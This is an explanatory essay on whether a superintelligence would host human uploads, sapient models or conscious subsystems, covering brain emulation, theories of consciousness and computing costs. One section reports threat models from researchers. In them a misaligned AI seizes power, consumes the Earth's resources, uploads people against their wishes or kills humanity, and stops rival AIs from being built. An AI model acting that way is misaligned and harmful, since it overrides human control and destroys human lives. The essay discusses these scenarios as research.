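# Would a superintelligence keep uploads and other simulated minds inside itself?

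## What does it mean for a superintelligence to hold human minds inside itself?

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. It would run on a great deal of computing hardware, some of which could in principle run other minds, including human ones. Philosophers, roboticists and AI researchers have written about this possibility since at least the early 1990s, usually while discussing a larger subject, such as whether humanity will outlive the machines it builds or whether the world we see is a simulation.

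An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a running computer emulation of a particular person's brain, made from a scan. A stored scan is scan data that no one is running. The host is the superintelligence whose hardware stores or runs another mind. A hosted mind is any mind that runs on the host's hardware, whether or not it takes part in the host's own thinking. Most writers on the subject assume substrate independence, the thesis that the right computations produce consciousness whatever material carries them out.

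### Making an upload

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, described the procedure that most later writers have in mind. A laboratory preserves a brain chemically, cuts it into very thin slices and images each slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another. Software then traces each cell through the images, identifies its type and connections, estimates how it responds to its neighbours, and records all this in a database. To run the emulation, a computer applies general rules of neural behaviour to the database and calculates the brain's state from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom bet that the parts and the local rules are enough to do this without anyone understanding how the whole brain produces a mind.

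An uploaded brain on its own would soon function poorly, because people deprived of sensation begin to think and perceive worse within a few days. So the upload also needs a body simulator, which turns motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, and an environment simulator, which provides the body's surroundings. The upload would probably wake with no memory of the time just before the scan, because scanning records the brain's structure but not its ongoing activity.

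*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes another theoretical route, in which tiny robots learn the behaviour of one neuron at a time and then take its place, until the whole brain has moved to a computer. Chalmers thinks an upload would probably be conscious. He treats whether it would be the same person as the original as a separate question, on which he has no settled view.

Human laboratories are nowhere near doing any of this to a person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes complete wiring maps for roundworms and fruit flies, but for humans only a map of a single cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. That is a limit of present-day neuroscience, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at neuroscience than we are.

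### Four ways of being inside

The simplest case is an upload that the host runs on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025) gives an example in which a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, has seized power and is covering the Earth with industry. If the AI cares about people even very slightly, it might scan their brains and run them as uploads while it uses up the planet, because uploads take fewer resources to keep than bodies do.

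The same AI might scan everyone and only store the data, perhaps in case it one day meets an alien civilisation willing to buy the scans. Nobody in such an archive thinks or feels anything, so one can reasonably doubt that an AI with only stored scans contains any minds. It could still produce minds later by running the data, which Chalmers would class as delayed uploading.

The host could create a mind without a scan, by modeling a person to predict what they would do. Suppose it is preparing for a negotiation and wants to know how a certain prime minister would answer each of a thousand possible offers. It builds a model of her and runs the model on every offer. A crude model would not be a person, but a sufficiently detailed one might be. If so, it is a sapient model, and the host has created someone, perhaps a thousand times, without intending to.

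A sapient model need not be an upload of its subject, or even much like one. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the actual memory, or report that there was none, because it reproduces the workings of the brain that wrote the diary. Sapient models could fall anywhere between the two. As the entry on mindcrime at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, points out, the moral problem arises if the model is a person, whether or not it is the same person as the one it represents.

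A superintelligence might also contain a subsystem that happens to be a mind. An example from LessWrong is a program that allocates memory across a cluster of computers. The most efficient design for that job might be a complete agent with a model of itself, and that might be enough to make it conscious. Such a mind might have very little in common with a human one, but a superintelligence could also arrive at human-like designs for some of its parts, or borrow them from brains it had scanned.

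A host runs uploads and stores scans deliberately, but sapient models and conscious subsystems could arise as by-products of good engineering, so even a host with no interest in people might end up with some inside it.

### Running on the hardware and taking part in the thinking

A superintelligence could run a human mind separately from its own thinking or use that mind as part of it. A company that rents out servers may run both kinds of program. It could shut down a bakery's website that it hosts, but it doesn't use the site's code to make its own decisions. Its payroll software may sit on the same machines, and if that software fails, the company pays people the wrong amount. One rough test is to imagine deleting the mind and ask whether the host would then reason any differently. If the host deleted an upload living in a simulated village, it might lose something it valued, but it would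 think as well as before. If it deleted its model of the prime minister, it would have to reason without that model's prediction of what the prime minister would do.

Both relations appear in the earliest direct treatment of the subject, *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He imagined a universe converted into computers, where human uploads live as tenants alongside AI programs and must earn the memory and computing cycles they use. He also imagined a vast mind recalling a human of the distant past in such detail that the person lives again as one of its thoughts, in "a cyberspace within a cyberspace". His later essay *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, published in Telepolis, describes an extreme case of the tenant, in which a simulated person in a simulated world runs unnoticed on a computer that gives no outward sign of the joys and pains inside.

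John Searle's Chinese Room, an older puzzle about machine understanding, raises the same distinction between running a program and having its thoughts. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the systems reply, according to which the man understands no Chinese but is part of a larger system that does. If so, whoever runs a program need not have its thoughts. Searle answered that even if the man memorised the rulebook, so that the entire system was inside his head, there would still be no understanding of Chinese anywhere.

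The distinction matters because people switch from one relation to the other in the middle of an argument. Efficiency, for example, is a fair reason to doubt that a host would use human minds as working parts. Evolution shaped human brains for life in human bodies, and a superintelligence could surely design a better component for almost any mental job. Moravec himself thought that uploads would compete badly with AIs, since they would need a simulated body and senses for every transaction. Some people conclude that a superintelligence would have no human minds in it, but the argument doesn't apply to an upload whom the host keeps out of affection, or because somebody else is paying, since that upload isn't there to do the host's thinking.

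The opposite mistake can also happen, when a rule suited to uploads is applied to sapient models. For example, a host might promise to leave its hosted minds alone. That promise makes sense for uploads in a world of their own, but it makes hardly any sense for a sapient model, which the host creates to question and would ordinarily switch off once it had its answer.

A host could ask an upload for advice by sending it letters, or it could read the upload's brain states at every step, and somewhere between these arrangements the upload becomes part of the host's reasoning. Even then, the two might not share feelings. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) considers a digital actor who plays a suffering character by "method acting". The performance might create a model of the character that really suffers, inside an actor who feels fine.

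### Where the question came from

Moravec expected people to survive mainly in the memories of the minds that replaced them. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he predicted that machine intelligence would gently eliminate humans but remember them kindly as its creators. He thought that if the great minds of the future spent even a tiny fraction of their energy on the human past, they would replay all of history many times over, and that the present moment was almost certainly one of the replays. He gave little reason to think they would do this, beyond observing that humans occasionally think about particular bacteria.

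Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, left open whether technologically mature civilisations would want to simulate their ancestors. He concluded that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching that stage, almost no mature civilisation runs many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. The second possibility bears on whether a superintelligence would host human minds. Bostrom suggested that advanced beings might find simulated ancestors scientifically worthless or an inefficient source of pleasure, or might come to see running them as wrong and enforce a ban. He also noted that simulated computers can run further simulated computers, so a mind could be several simulations deep.

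*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) moved the setting from a civilisation to the inside of a single AI. Bostrom's term "mindcrime" covers moral harm done by an AI's internal computations, for example to conscious beings within them. Earlier writing had mostly treated human minds inside a machine as a curiosity or a form of immortality, but Bostrom saw the potential for atrocity.

The latest round of the discussion grew out of a dispute over whether humans would survive a misaligned superintelligence. From 2022 onwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued to a growing public audience that it would kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI indifferent to people would use the matter and energy they depend on, and would also have reason to stop them from building a rival. He granted that an AI that cared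 about people would keep some alive, just as horses are still around after the arrival of cars because some people like them. But he thought that getting an AI to care about humans even a tiny bit was almost as hard as giving it the right goals. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the book's conclusion but call it the nearest thing to a canonical statement of the case.

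In notes on fatalities that belong to the same dispute, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average around half of the people alive at the time would die. He doesn't count people as dead if they agree to be uploaded or would accept it on reflection, but he does count people whom the AI uploads against their considered wishes. He also leaves out any unrelated humans whom an AI might simulate later. Whether everyone would die is therefore a separate question from whether a superintelligence would hold human minds. It could destroy every human body and run millions of uploads, or leave humanity in peace on Earth and hold no human minds.

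Soares and Greenblatt agree that people would die if an AI had no reason to keep them. They disagree about how likely it is to have a reason, which depends on the host's goals. The most obvious reason is that the host cares about people, even very slightly. It might also find human minds useful as workers or objects of study, or need to predict people or other beings who resemble them. Or it might keep people in order to trade, either with aliens it meets or through acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. The host's motive would also largely determine what sort of existence the minds had. A host that cared about its uploads would have reason to run them and give them a decent world. One that was waiting to trade them could leave them in storage for a billion years, and one that only wanted predictions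 might never scan anyone.

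## Can one conscious mind contain another?

A host might try to keep people inside itself for any of these reasons and fail, because the uploads might not be conscious. A computer emulation of a brain may have no experiences, however convincingly it talks about them. Or an upload may be conscious while it runs on its own but stop being conscious once it becomes part of a larger mind. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether emulations could have experiences, but comparatively few have asked whether one mind can exist inside another.

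### Would an upload be conscious?

Functionalists think a state is a pain because of its causes, such as damage, and its effects, such as worry and wincing. On this view, brain tissue matters only because its organisation lets it have states with such causes and effects, and a computer with the same organisation would feel the same pain. This is the usual reason for believing in substrate independence. Bostrom and Shulman accept the consequence that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious. Biological theorists disagree because they think consciousness needs living tissue, or at least something that living tissue has and a computer lacks.

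Chalmers sides with the functionalists. His main argument starts from gradual uploading. Suppose tiny robots replace Ines's neurons one at a time until she has no brain tissue left. Each robot responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so Ines behaves just as she would have otherwise, and at every stage she says that she is conscious. Her consciousness either vanishes suddenly, fades out, or stays.

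If Ines's consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If that replacement were split into ten smaller ones, either the loss would turn out to be gradual after all, or her whole mental life would have depended on a tiny fragment of a neuron. If her consciousness faded, then halfway through she might be seeing in black and white while she describes an orange sunset in detail and believes every word. She would be thinking clearly but be badly wrong about what she was experiencing at that moment. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe, so he concludes that her consciousness would stay. He thinks an extension of the argument shows that her experiences would also remain the same in kind.

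The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does that affects its neighbours. It also relies on our reluctance to think that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. A biological theorist can reply that Ines's reports prove nothing, since the robots ensure that she will keep making them whatever happens to her experience.

Chalmers adds that we have no idea how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, so we should assume by default that both can be. This argument is weaker. The philosopher Ned Block had already pointed out in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that we know brains can be conscious, because we have brains and are conscious. We have no comparable evidence about anything else.

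John Searle, who devised the Chinese Room, thought that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology and that running a program could not do the same. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a related view in 2025, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, whose brains constantly regulate a body and keep it alive. He also argued that brains don't divide neatly into hardware and software as computers do. An emulation of Ines would calculate what her neurons do without being alive.

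People often support the biological view by saying that a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet. Chalmers agrees, but notes that a simulated computer really is a computer. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while being a computer depends only on how its parts affect one another. We can't draw a conclusion about consciousness from the rainstorm until we know whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like being a computer.

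Kanai and Ma's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) tries to specify what an emulation would have to share with a brain. Its toy example is a machine with two memory cells, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, x takes y's old value, while y takes x's old value, flipped if the current input is 1. The machine outputs x. If x starts at 0 and y at 1, and every input is 0, the output runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

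An engineer could get the same outputs from a long row of logic gates, with a fresh copy of x and y for every step, or from an enormous table listing the output for every possible series of inputs. But holding y at 1 in the original machine makes it output 1 at every later step. The row of gates has no single y to hold, only a separate copy for each step, and the table has no y at all.

Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on causal organisation of this inner kind, any physical system that reproduces the organisation also reproduces the consciousness, whether or not we call it a simulation. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it does separate emulations that might be conscious from things that merely resemble them, such as a film of a brain or a stored scan of its wiring.

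The distinction could matter a great deal to an upload whose host was trying to save computing power. The host might replace parts of Ines with tables of the answers she would have given. She might gradually stop experiencing anything, and because she would still talk exactly as before, nobody could detect the loss from her conversation.

None of this refutes Seth. Kanai and Ma grant that a digital emulation may fail if consciousness depends on biological chemistry, and they ask critics to say which ingredient is missing. Seth's answer is life. A computer could simulate Ines's metabolism along with her neurons, but that would help only if metabolism matters because of how it is organised, rather than because of the chemistry itself. Functionalism still seems more likely, because it is hard to see what being alive could add to Ines's experience except by changing what her neurons do. But nobody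 has a test for consciousness that could settle the question.

### Putnam's bees and Block's tiny people

Even supposing that uploads can be conscious, there is still the question of whether they can be conscious inside another mind, a problem functionalism has faced almost from the start. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam proposed that being in pain is a functional state of a whole organism. To feel pain, a creature must have the right kind of functional organisation, which can be written as a table. For every internal state and combination of sensory inputs, the table gives the probabilities of each next state and each movement. Putnam thought the organisation would have to include something like preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally respond to damage.

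He then added the condition that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that separately have this kind of organisation. His only stated reason was to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature that feels pain.

If Putnam's condition is right, a superintelligence could lose its own capacity for pain by keeping people inside itself, though the people would be unaffected. Ines meets the condition because she doesn't consist of smaller creatures that can feel pain, but a host that has her among its parts might not.

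It is unclear how strictly to read the rule. Block noted that it forbids very little if it only rules out dividing a creature into parts that *all* have minds. A host made up of Ines and a great deal of mindless software would pass. If the rule forbids any sentient part, it implies that pregnant women cannot feel pain. Block therefore considered a version that forbids only sentient parts that play a crucial role in the whole's functional organisation. Under this version, Ines could live in a simulated village inside the host without affecting whether the host has a mind, but if the host used her to think, it might not count as having one.

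Block argued that even this version was wrong. He imagined a distant region of space where matter is infinitely divisible and some intelligent creatures are smaller than our elementary particles. These creatures build ships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them in formations that behave like ordinary carbon, oxygen and other elements. You settle there without knowing this, eat the local plants and breathe the local air. After a few years, most of your body consists of these crewed ships, but your synapses work as they always did. Block saw no reason to think that you would have lost the ability to feel pain, although your brain now constantly depends on other minds.

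Block was much more doubtful about a robot with a human-looking body and a hollow head full of little men. Each man watches a bank of lights and a card on the wall, and presses a particular button when a particular combination comes up. Together they carry out a complete functional description of you. In another version, the population of China, then about a billion people, does the men's job for an hour, with two-way radios in place of the buttons and satellites in place of the card. The artificial body they run responds to everything as you would. According to functionalism, the whole system should have your mental states, but Block thought there was good reason to doubt that it would feel anything.

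Both cases put minds inside a larger system, so the presence of inner minds can't explain why Block judged them differently. He suggested that the important difference is what the inner minds do. The crews of the tiny ships keep your brain's physics the same, so a psychologist or neuroscientist examining you would notice nothing new. The citizens with radios replace the brain with something human neuroscience doesn't apply to.

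Block also observed that people design such systems to mimic us. If the robot screams, the best explanation is that its makers wanted it to scream when you would, so the scream is poor evidence of pain. This objection applies more to sapient models than to uploads. A sapient model says "ouch" because the host built it to predict when somebody would say that, whereas an upload says it because it is running through the same steps that made the original person say it. The upload's "ouch" is therefore better evidence that somebody is suffering.

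Schwitzgebel (2012), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, thinks Block's doubts about the larger system are a prejudice. He imagines mammoth-like aliens who appreciate Shakespeare, hold political office and marry. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects in place of neurons, and no single insect knows anything of Shakespeare. If we would accept such an alien as conscious on meeting it, Schwitzgebel sees no reason to change our minds on learning about the insects. He thinks making the insects cleverer shouldn't matter either, as long as they go on doing the same work, because it would be odd if your own consciousness depended on your neurons being stupid.

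In all of these stories, the doubt is about whether the larger mind is conscious. Nobody supposes that the citizens of China fall unconscious when they switch on their radios. But one prominent theory of consciousness implies that uploads might lose consciousness when they join a host.

### The exclusion postulate

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a property of physical systems, measured by a quantity called phi. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, explains it roughly as follows. A system has information to the extent that its present state, rather than its surroundings, determines which past and future states are possible for it. That information is integrated to the extent that it depends on causal connections among the system's parts. Phi can be pictured as the amount of information lost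 when the system is cut in two at the place where the cut does the least damage.

Almost anything with interacting parts has a little phi. Without a further rule, Ines's brain would be conscious, and so would each half of it, each neuron, each molecule in the neuron, and the city where she lives. IIT's exclusion postulate prevents this. In a formulation Mørch quotes, "of all overlapping sets of elements, only one set can be conscious", and that is the set with the most phi. To apply the rule, one finds the set with the highest phi, rules out everything that overlaps with it, and repeats the search among whatever is left. Tononi and Koch (2015) treat five features of experience as axioms, and derive the postulate from the one they also call exclusion.

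Under the postulate, if the host as a whole has more phi than Ines, who is part of it, then the host is conscious and she is not. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* applies the same reasoning to ordinary people. If the members of a group communicated so obsessively that the group's phi exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and they would become unconscious "zombies". The article suggests that this might happen even to a besotted couple.

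Sharing hardware with a host would not be enough to end Ines's consciousness. Suppose that the only link between them is a thin cable that carries an occasional message. Cutting the cable does very little damage, so the combined system has very little phi, far less than Ines has on her own. The rest of the host could be conscious too, since it doesn't overlap with her. Her consciousness would be in danger if traffic between them were so heavy in both directions that any cut through the combined system would do serious damage.

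Exclusion may be irrelevant under IIT, because phi depends on what physical parts do to one another, and two machines can do the same job with very different parts. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of three small devices that each count eight coins and then open a tollbooth gate. They respond identically to every coin, but their internal wiring differs, so under IIT they are not equivalent in experience.

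A conventional computer that emulates a brain is a much larger case of the same mismatch. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) reports a demonstration by Findlay and colleagues in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system, but the computer's causal structure is nothing like that of the system. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes more generally that an ordinary computer probably breaks up into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it is running. If so, an upload on a conventional machine isn't conscious at all. Under IIT, though, a silicon brain with physical connections very like those of a natural brain would be conscious as we are.

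These two consequences would rarely apply to the same upload. On conventional hardware, the host can't exclude Ines's consciousness because she isn't conscious and the host isn't unified. On brain-like chips, Ines is conscious but can lose her consciousness if the host is integrated enough. A host that believed IIT and cared about Ines would give her her own brain-like hardware and limit its connections to her.

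Schwitzgebel objects that the exclusion postulate makes consciousness depend on absurdly small changes elsewhere. An election could have so many voters and ballot measures that the country's phi came close to that of a human brain. If one more ballot then pushed the country's phi higher than that of a brain, every voter would lose consciousness at once, though they would all go on talking and voting as before. Ines could lose consciousness in the same way if the host added one more connection far from her and its phi passed hers. If the host removed the connection a week later, she would be conscious again, with memories of a week she had never experienced.

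Blackmon's *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (2021) makes the objection more general. Whether a system has the *most* of something depends on what else exists, so under IIT one physical system can be conscious while an exact duplicate is not, if the duplicate is part of a larger system. This is awkward for a theory that aims to explain consciousness by what a system is in itself. Blackmon thinks IIT should drop the exclusion postulate and accept that conscious systems can overlap.

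Tononi defends exclusion partly by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we shouldn't suppose more things exist than we need to. He also finds it absurd that two people talking should produce a third consciousness. Schwitzgebel replies that someone who grants a tiny amount of consciousness to a photodiode can't rely on common sense about groups. He also doubts that Occam's razor gives clear answers about parts and wholes, since we don't usually deny that hydrogen atoms exist just because we have already counted the protons and electrons.

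IIT also implies something like the fading that Chalmers found incredible. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that if two systems can work identically but differ in experience, a person could be switched from one to the other and back with no way to notice the change. A host could do this to an upload by moving it between brain-like and conventional chips. Bostrom and Shulman reject IIT for a related reason. They think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why we talk about consciousness, whereas IIT allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychology.

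The objections to exclusion are strong, and critics can reject it and keep the rest of IIT. But rejecting it would not quite show that one conscious mind can contain another. Mørch agrees that earlier defences of exclusion have serious problems, but still argues, on grounds independent of IIT, that conscious systems can never overlap. If that is right, every theory of consciousness needs a rule for deciding which of two overlapping candidates is conscious, and that rule might favour the host.

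### The same upload, alone and wired in

Suppose the host first runs Ines separately, in a simulated town where she has a house, a river view and a few neighbours, and writes to her once a month about bridges. Later it connects her directly to its own planning. It sends draft designs to her visual system, detects her doubts before she puts them into words, and steers her attention from moment to moment. Its other subsystems wait for her reactions before they continue.

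On the biological view, nobody is conscious in either arrangement, so the wiring makes no difference. IIT gives the same answer if the host uses conventional hardware. If it uses brain-like chips, Ines is conscious in her town, and whether she stays conscious once wired into the host depends on how the two are connected. If the host only read her brain states, the influence would run one way and the two wouldn't integrate. But it also sends her designs and redirects her attention, and its own work depends on her replies. With enough such connections, the combined system will have more phi than she does, and from then on it will have experiences and she will have none.

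Ines is much safer under functionalism. She is conscious in the town because she has the right organisation, and she stays conscious as long as she keeps it, whatever else she belongs to. The wiring would change her experiences, but she would still be the one having them. Designs would appear before her eyes without warning, and her attention would jump about for reasons she couldn't trace.

The host could still end Ines's experience by interfering too heavily. If it overwrote her brain states so often that her next thought depended mainly on the host and hardly on her last one, the hardware would no longer be running anything with her organisation. A functionalist would then have no reason to think she was still there.

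Global workspace theory usually gives a similar answer. According to this theory, a mind has many specialised modules for things like vision, memory and speech, and information becomes conscious when a central hub, the workspace, broadcasts it to all of them. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* notes that one can treat the workspace as a purely functional arrangement. In that case a faithful emulation of Ines has one, and she is conscious in her town. After the host wires her in, she consciously sees a design if her own workspace still broadcasts it from her visual system to her memory, judgement and inner voice. The host might be conscious as well, with a far larger workspace in which all of Ines counts as one module.

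Mørch raises a problem here, based on an old puzzle about clouds. A cloud minus one droplet would also count as a cloud, so an ordinary cloud seems to contain a huge number of slightly smaller clouds. Similarly, Ines's workspace minus any one neuron is still a workspace, so workspace theory, read literally, implies that she has an enormous number of overlapping minds. A workspace theorist could avoid this by saying that only the largest workspace in any overlapping group is conscious. But that rule is effectively an exclusion postulate, and it would make Ines unconscious as soon as her workspace became part of the host's. Mørch finds that no workspace theorist has yet adopted such a rule.

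A less drastic rule would treat near-copies as one mind but wouldn't apply to separate workspaces. The philosopher François Kammerer has proposed a different kind of restricted rule to explain why the United States isn't conscious. Restricted rules allow conscious beings to nest in some circumstances and forbid it in others, as Schwitzgebel explains in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* So Ines could be safe even if some limit on nesting is correct, as long as that limit doesn't apply to the way the host uses her.

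### Minds that partly merge

So far Ines and the host have had separate experiences, even when they shared hardware. The same is true in Block's China example, where the nation might be in agony while every citizen is bored, because nothing in the story requires any citizen to feel what the nation feels. If the wiring became dense enough, though, Ines and the host might have some of the very same experiences.

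The nearest thing to a real example is the Hogan twins, Krista and Tatiana, who are joined at the head and share some brain tissue. According to Mørch, Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. They also share some other sensations, but not everything. Several philosophers take this as a sign that their consciousness partly overlaps. Cochrane (2020) describes this possibility as a single experience belonging to two subjects at once, without the two becoming one person. A more cautious interpretation is that a signal from Krista's eye causes one experience in her and another, very similar one in Tatiana. It is hard to see how we could tell from the twins' reports which interpretation is correct.

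Mørch discusses Basile's argument that two minds can't share an experience. Basile thinks that every part of an experience takes some of its character from the rest, so that coffee in Naples doesn't taste quite the same as coffee in Edinburgh. If so, a pain that Ines feels along with the smell of her river can't be the same pain that the host feels along with ten thousand bridge designs. Mørch calls this a powerful argument but doubts that experiences affect one another so thoroughly. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Ines and the host can't share experiences. They could still share a brain while having different experiences.

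Roelofs argues that minds could be joined more intimately, with the experiences of different subjects unified in the way we ordinarily think only one subject's experiences can be. This is probably possible, on Roelofs's view, only when one subject is part of the other or they share parts. Properly related subjects could then form a single overarching consciousness "without themselves being dissolved". For example, Ines might see the left half of a bridge design and another upload the right half, while the host saw the whole bridge through both of them. Ines's view would be part of the host's, and she would still have it herself.

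If Roelofs is right, Ines and the host could both be conscious, contrary to IIT. A mind could become part of a larger one and still exist, as a street does when a growing city absorbs it. Roelofs concedes that this conception of subjects is very unfamiliar, and one objection in the same work is that we can't imagine such a thing. That objection isn't very strong, since no human has had the opportunity to become part of a larger mind.

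Some arrangements may have no definite number of minds in them. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *Counting Subjects* that there can be cases between no conscious subject and one, and between one and several, because the processes underlying consciousness are complicated and come in degrees. Suppose the host connected Ines to itself one link at a time over several years. At the start there would clearly be a woman in a town, and at the end there might clearly be one large mind that remembered being her. At some point in the middle, there might be no answer to whether Ines was still there, even if the host knew everything about every circuit.

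## What would it cost to store or run human minds?

To keep Ines in her simulated town, the host needs memory to store her and computing power to run her. How much it needs depends on how closely it has to simulate her neurons. It might only have to reproduce the timing of each neuron's firing, or it might have to track the chemistry inside every cell. Nobody knows how much detail is needed, so in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom made a separate estimate for each level.

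### One brain

In a spiking network, each neuron is a simple unit that fires once it has received enough input. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons. Storing these at 8 bytes each takes 8,000 terabytes, and running the network in real time takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second.

An electrophysiological model also tracks the voltages along each neuron. It divides the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments, stores ten quantities for each, and performs a thousand operations on each compartment ten thousand times a second. It needs barely more storage than the spiking network but 10,000 times the computing power. More detailed models need far more of both.

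| What the emulation tracks | Storage per brain (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| When neurons fire | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages along each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Amounts of metabolic chemicals | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| States and locations of proteins | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Carlsmith (2020) gave a much lower estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. But this estimate is for matching human abilities, and a computer that powerful might design bridges as well as Ines without reproducing any of her mind.

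Still, a host that understood brains well might run her with fewer resources than the table suggests. Bostrom points out that the brain probably has a lot of redundancy because its parts are noisy and unreliable, and that better hardware could do without it. The host would have to choose its shortcuts carefully, since some might remove the organisation that makes her conscious.

By 2025, researchers had not agreed on the right level of detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements radically uncertain. A simple program updates every synapse about ten thousand times a second, but a typical human neuron at rest fires only a few times a second, so nearly all of those updates are unnecessary. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected the two methods to be about equally fast, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate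 that the event-driven method could cut the computing needed for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, though it would save less in a dense, highly active network.

They also note that their estimates leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. This omission would matter a great deal to Ines, because an upload run on such a model could talk about her childhood but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation. A host that wanted her to have a life would need to run more than the basic model.

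Simulating her body and her town would take little computation by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed simulation of all the body's muscles would take around 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a world convincing to every sense several times that. The host can save computation by leaving out detail that people wouldn't notice. They can miss a 20% change in an object's length if they aren't paying attention to it. Bostrom adds that a simulator can leave out microscopic detail until somebody looks through a microscope.

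Simulating Ines's house and river adds less than a thousandth to the total computation if her brain takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, but nearly doubles it if her brain takes only 10¹⁵. Her neighbours could take far more computation than the house and river, since each of them would be another upload if they were real people.

### Making the scan

Before the host can run anyone, it has to scan them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the images are at least 200,000 times larger than the electrophysiological model. If the host knew which details mattered, it could extract the model and delete the images. If it wasn't sure, it would have to keep them, though recent methods can compress such data by a factor of up to 128. An archive of everyone alive might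 therefore take from about 10²⁶ bytes for the models alone to more than 10³¹ for uncompressed images.

Even the full images might leave something out. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons clearly, but they show little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has, and these affect how it responds. A host could infer some of what was missing. In one part of the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, describes a $100,000 prize for the first demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from static brain data, such as a wiring map. Nobody had won it by December 2025.

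Even imaging a whole human brain would overwhelm human laboratories. The team that mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about 0.00007% of a brain, collected 1.4 petabytes of images. Software traced the neurons, and experts then spent over three and a half hours correcting each tracing they checked. At that rate, correcting the tracings of all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on LessWrong, gives the same total, but predicts that physical scanning will become the limit once advanced AI can do the correcting.

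AI has already made it much cheaper to correct errors in brain maps. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Two years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that new methods had cut the cost of proofreading to roughly that of imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes the cost of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 a neuron, a map of one human brain would cost $86 billion.

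At present speeds, imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. X-ray imaging is much faster. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration, has used it to scan a cubic millimetre a minute, which is fast enough to image a whole brain in a little over two years. However, its images are too coarse to show synapses. A superintelligence that wanted to scan eight billion people would need a vastly better scanner.

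Researchers have made more progress in running brain-sized models. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, roughly as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. It didn't emulate any particular person, because the researchers had no map of anyone's synapses and filled in the wiring from brain imaging that shows only how strongly regions connect.

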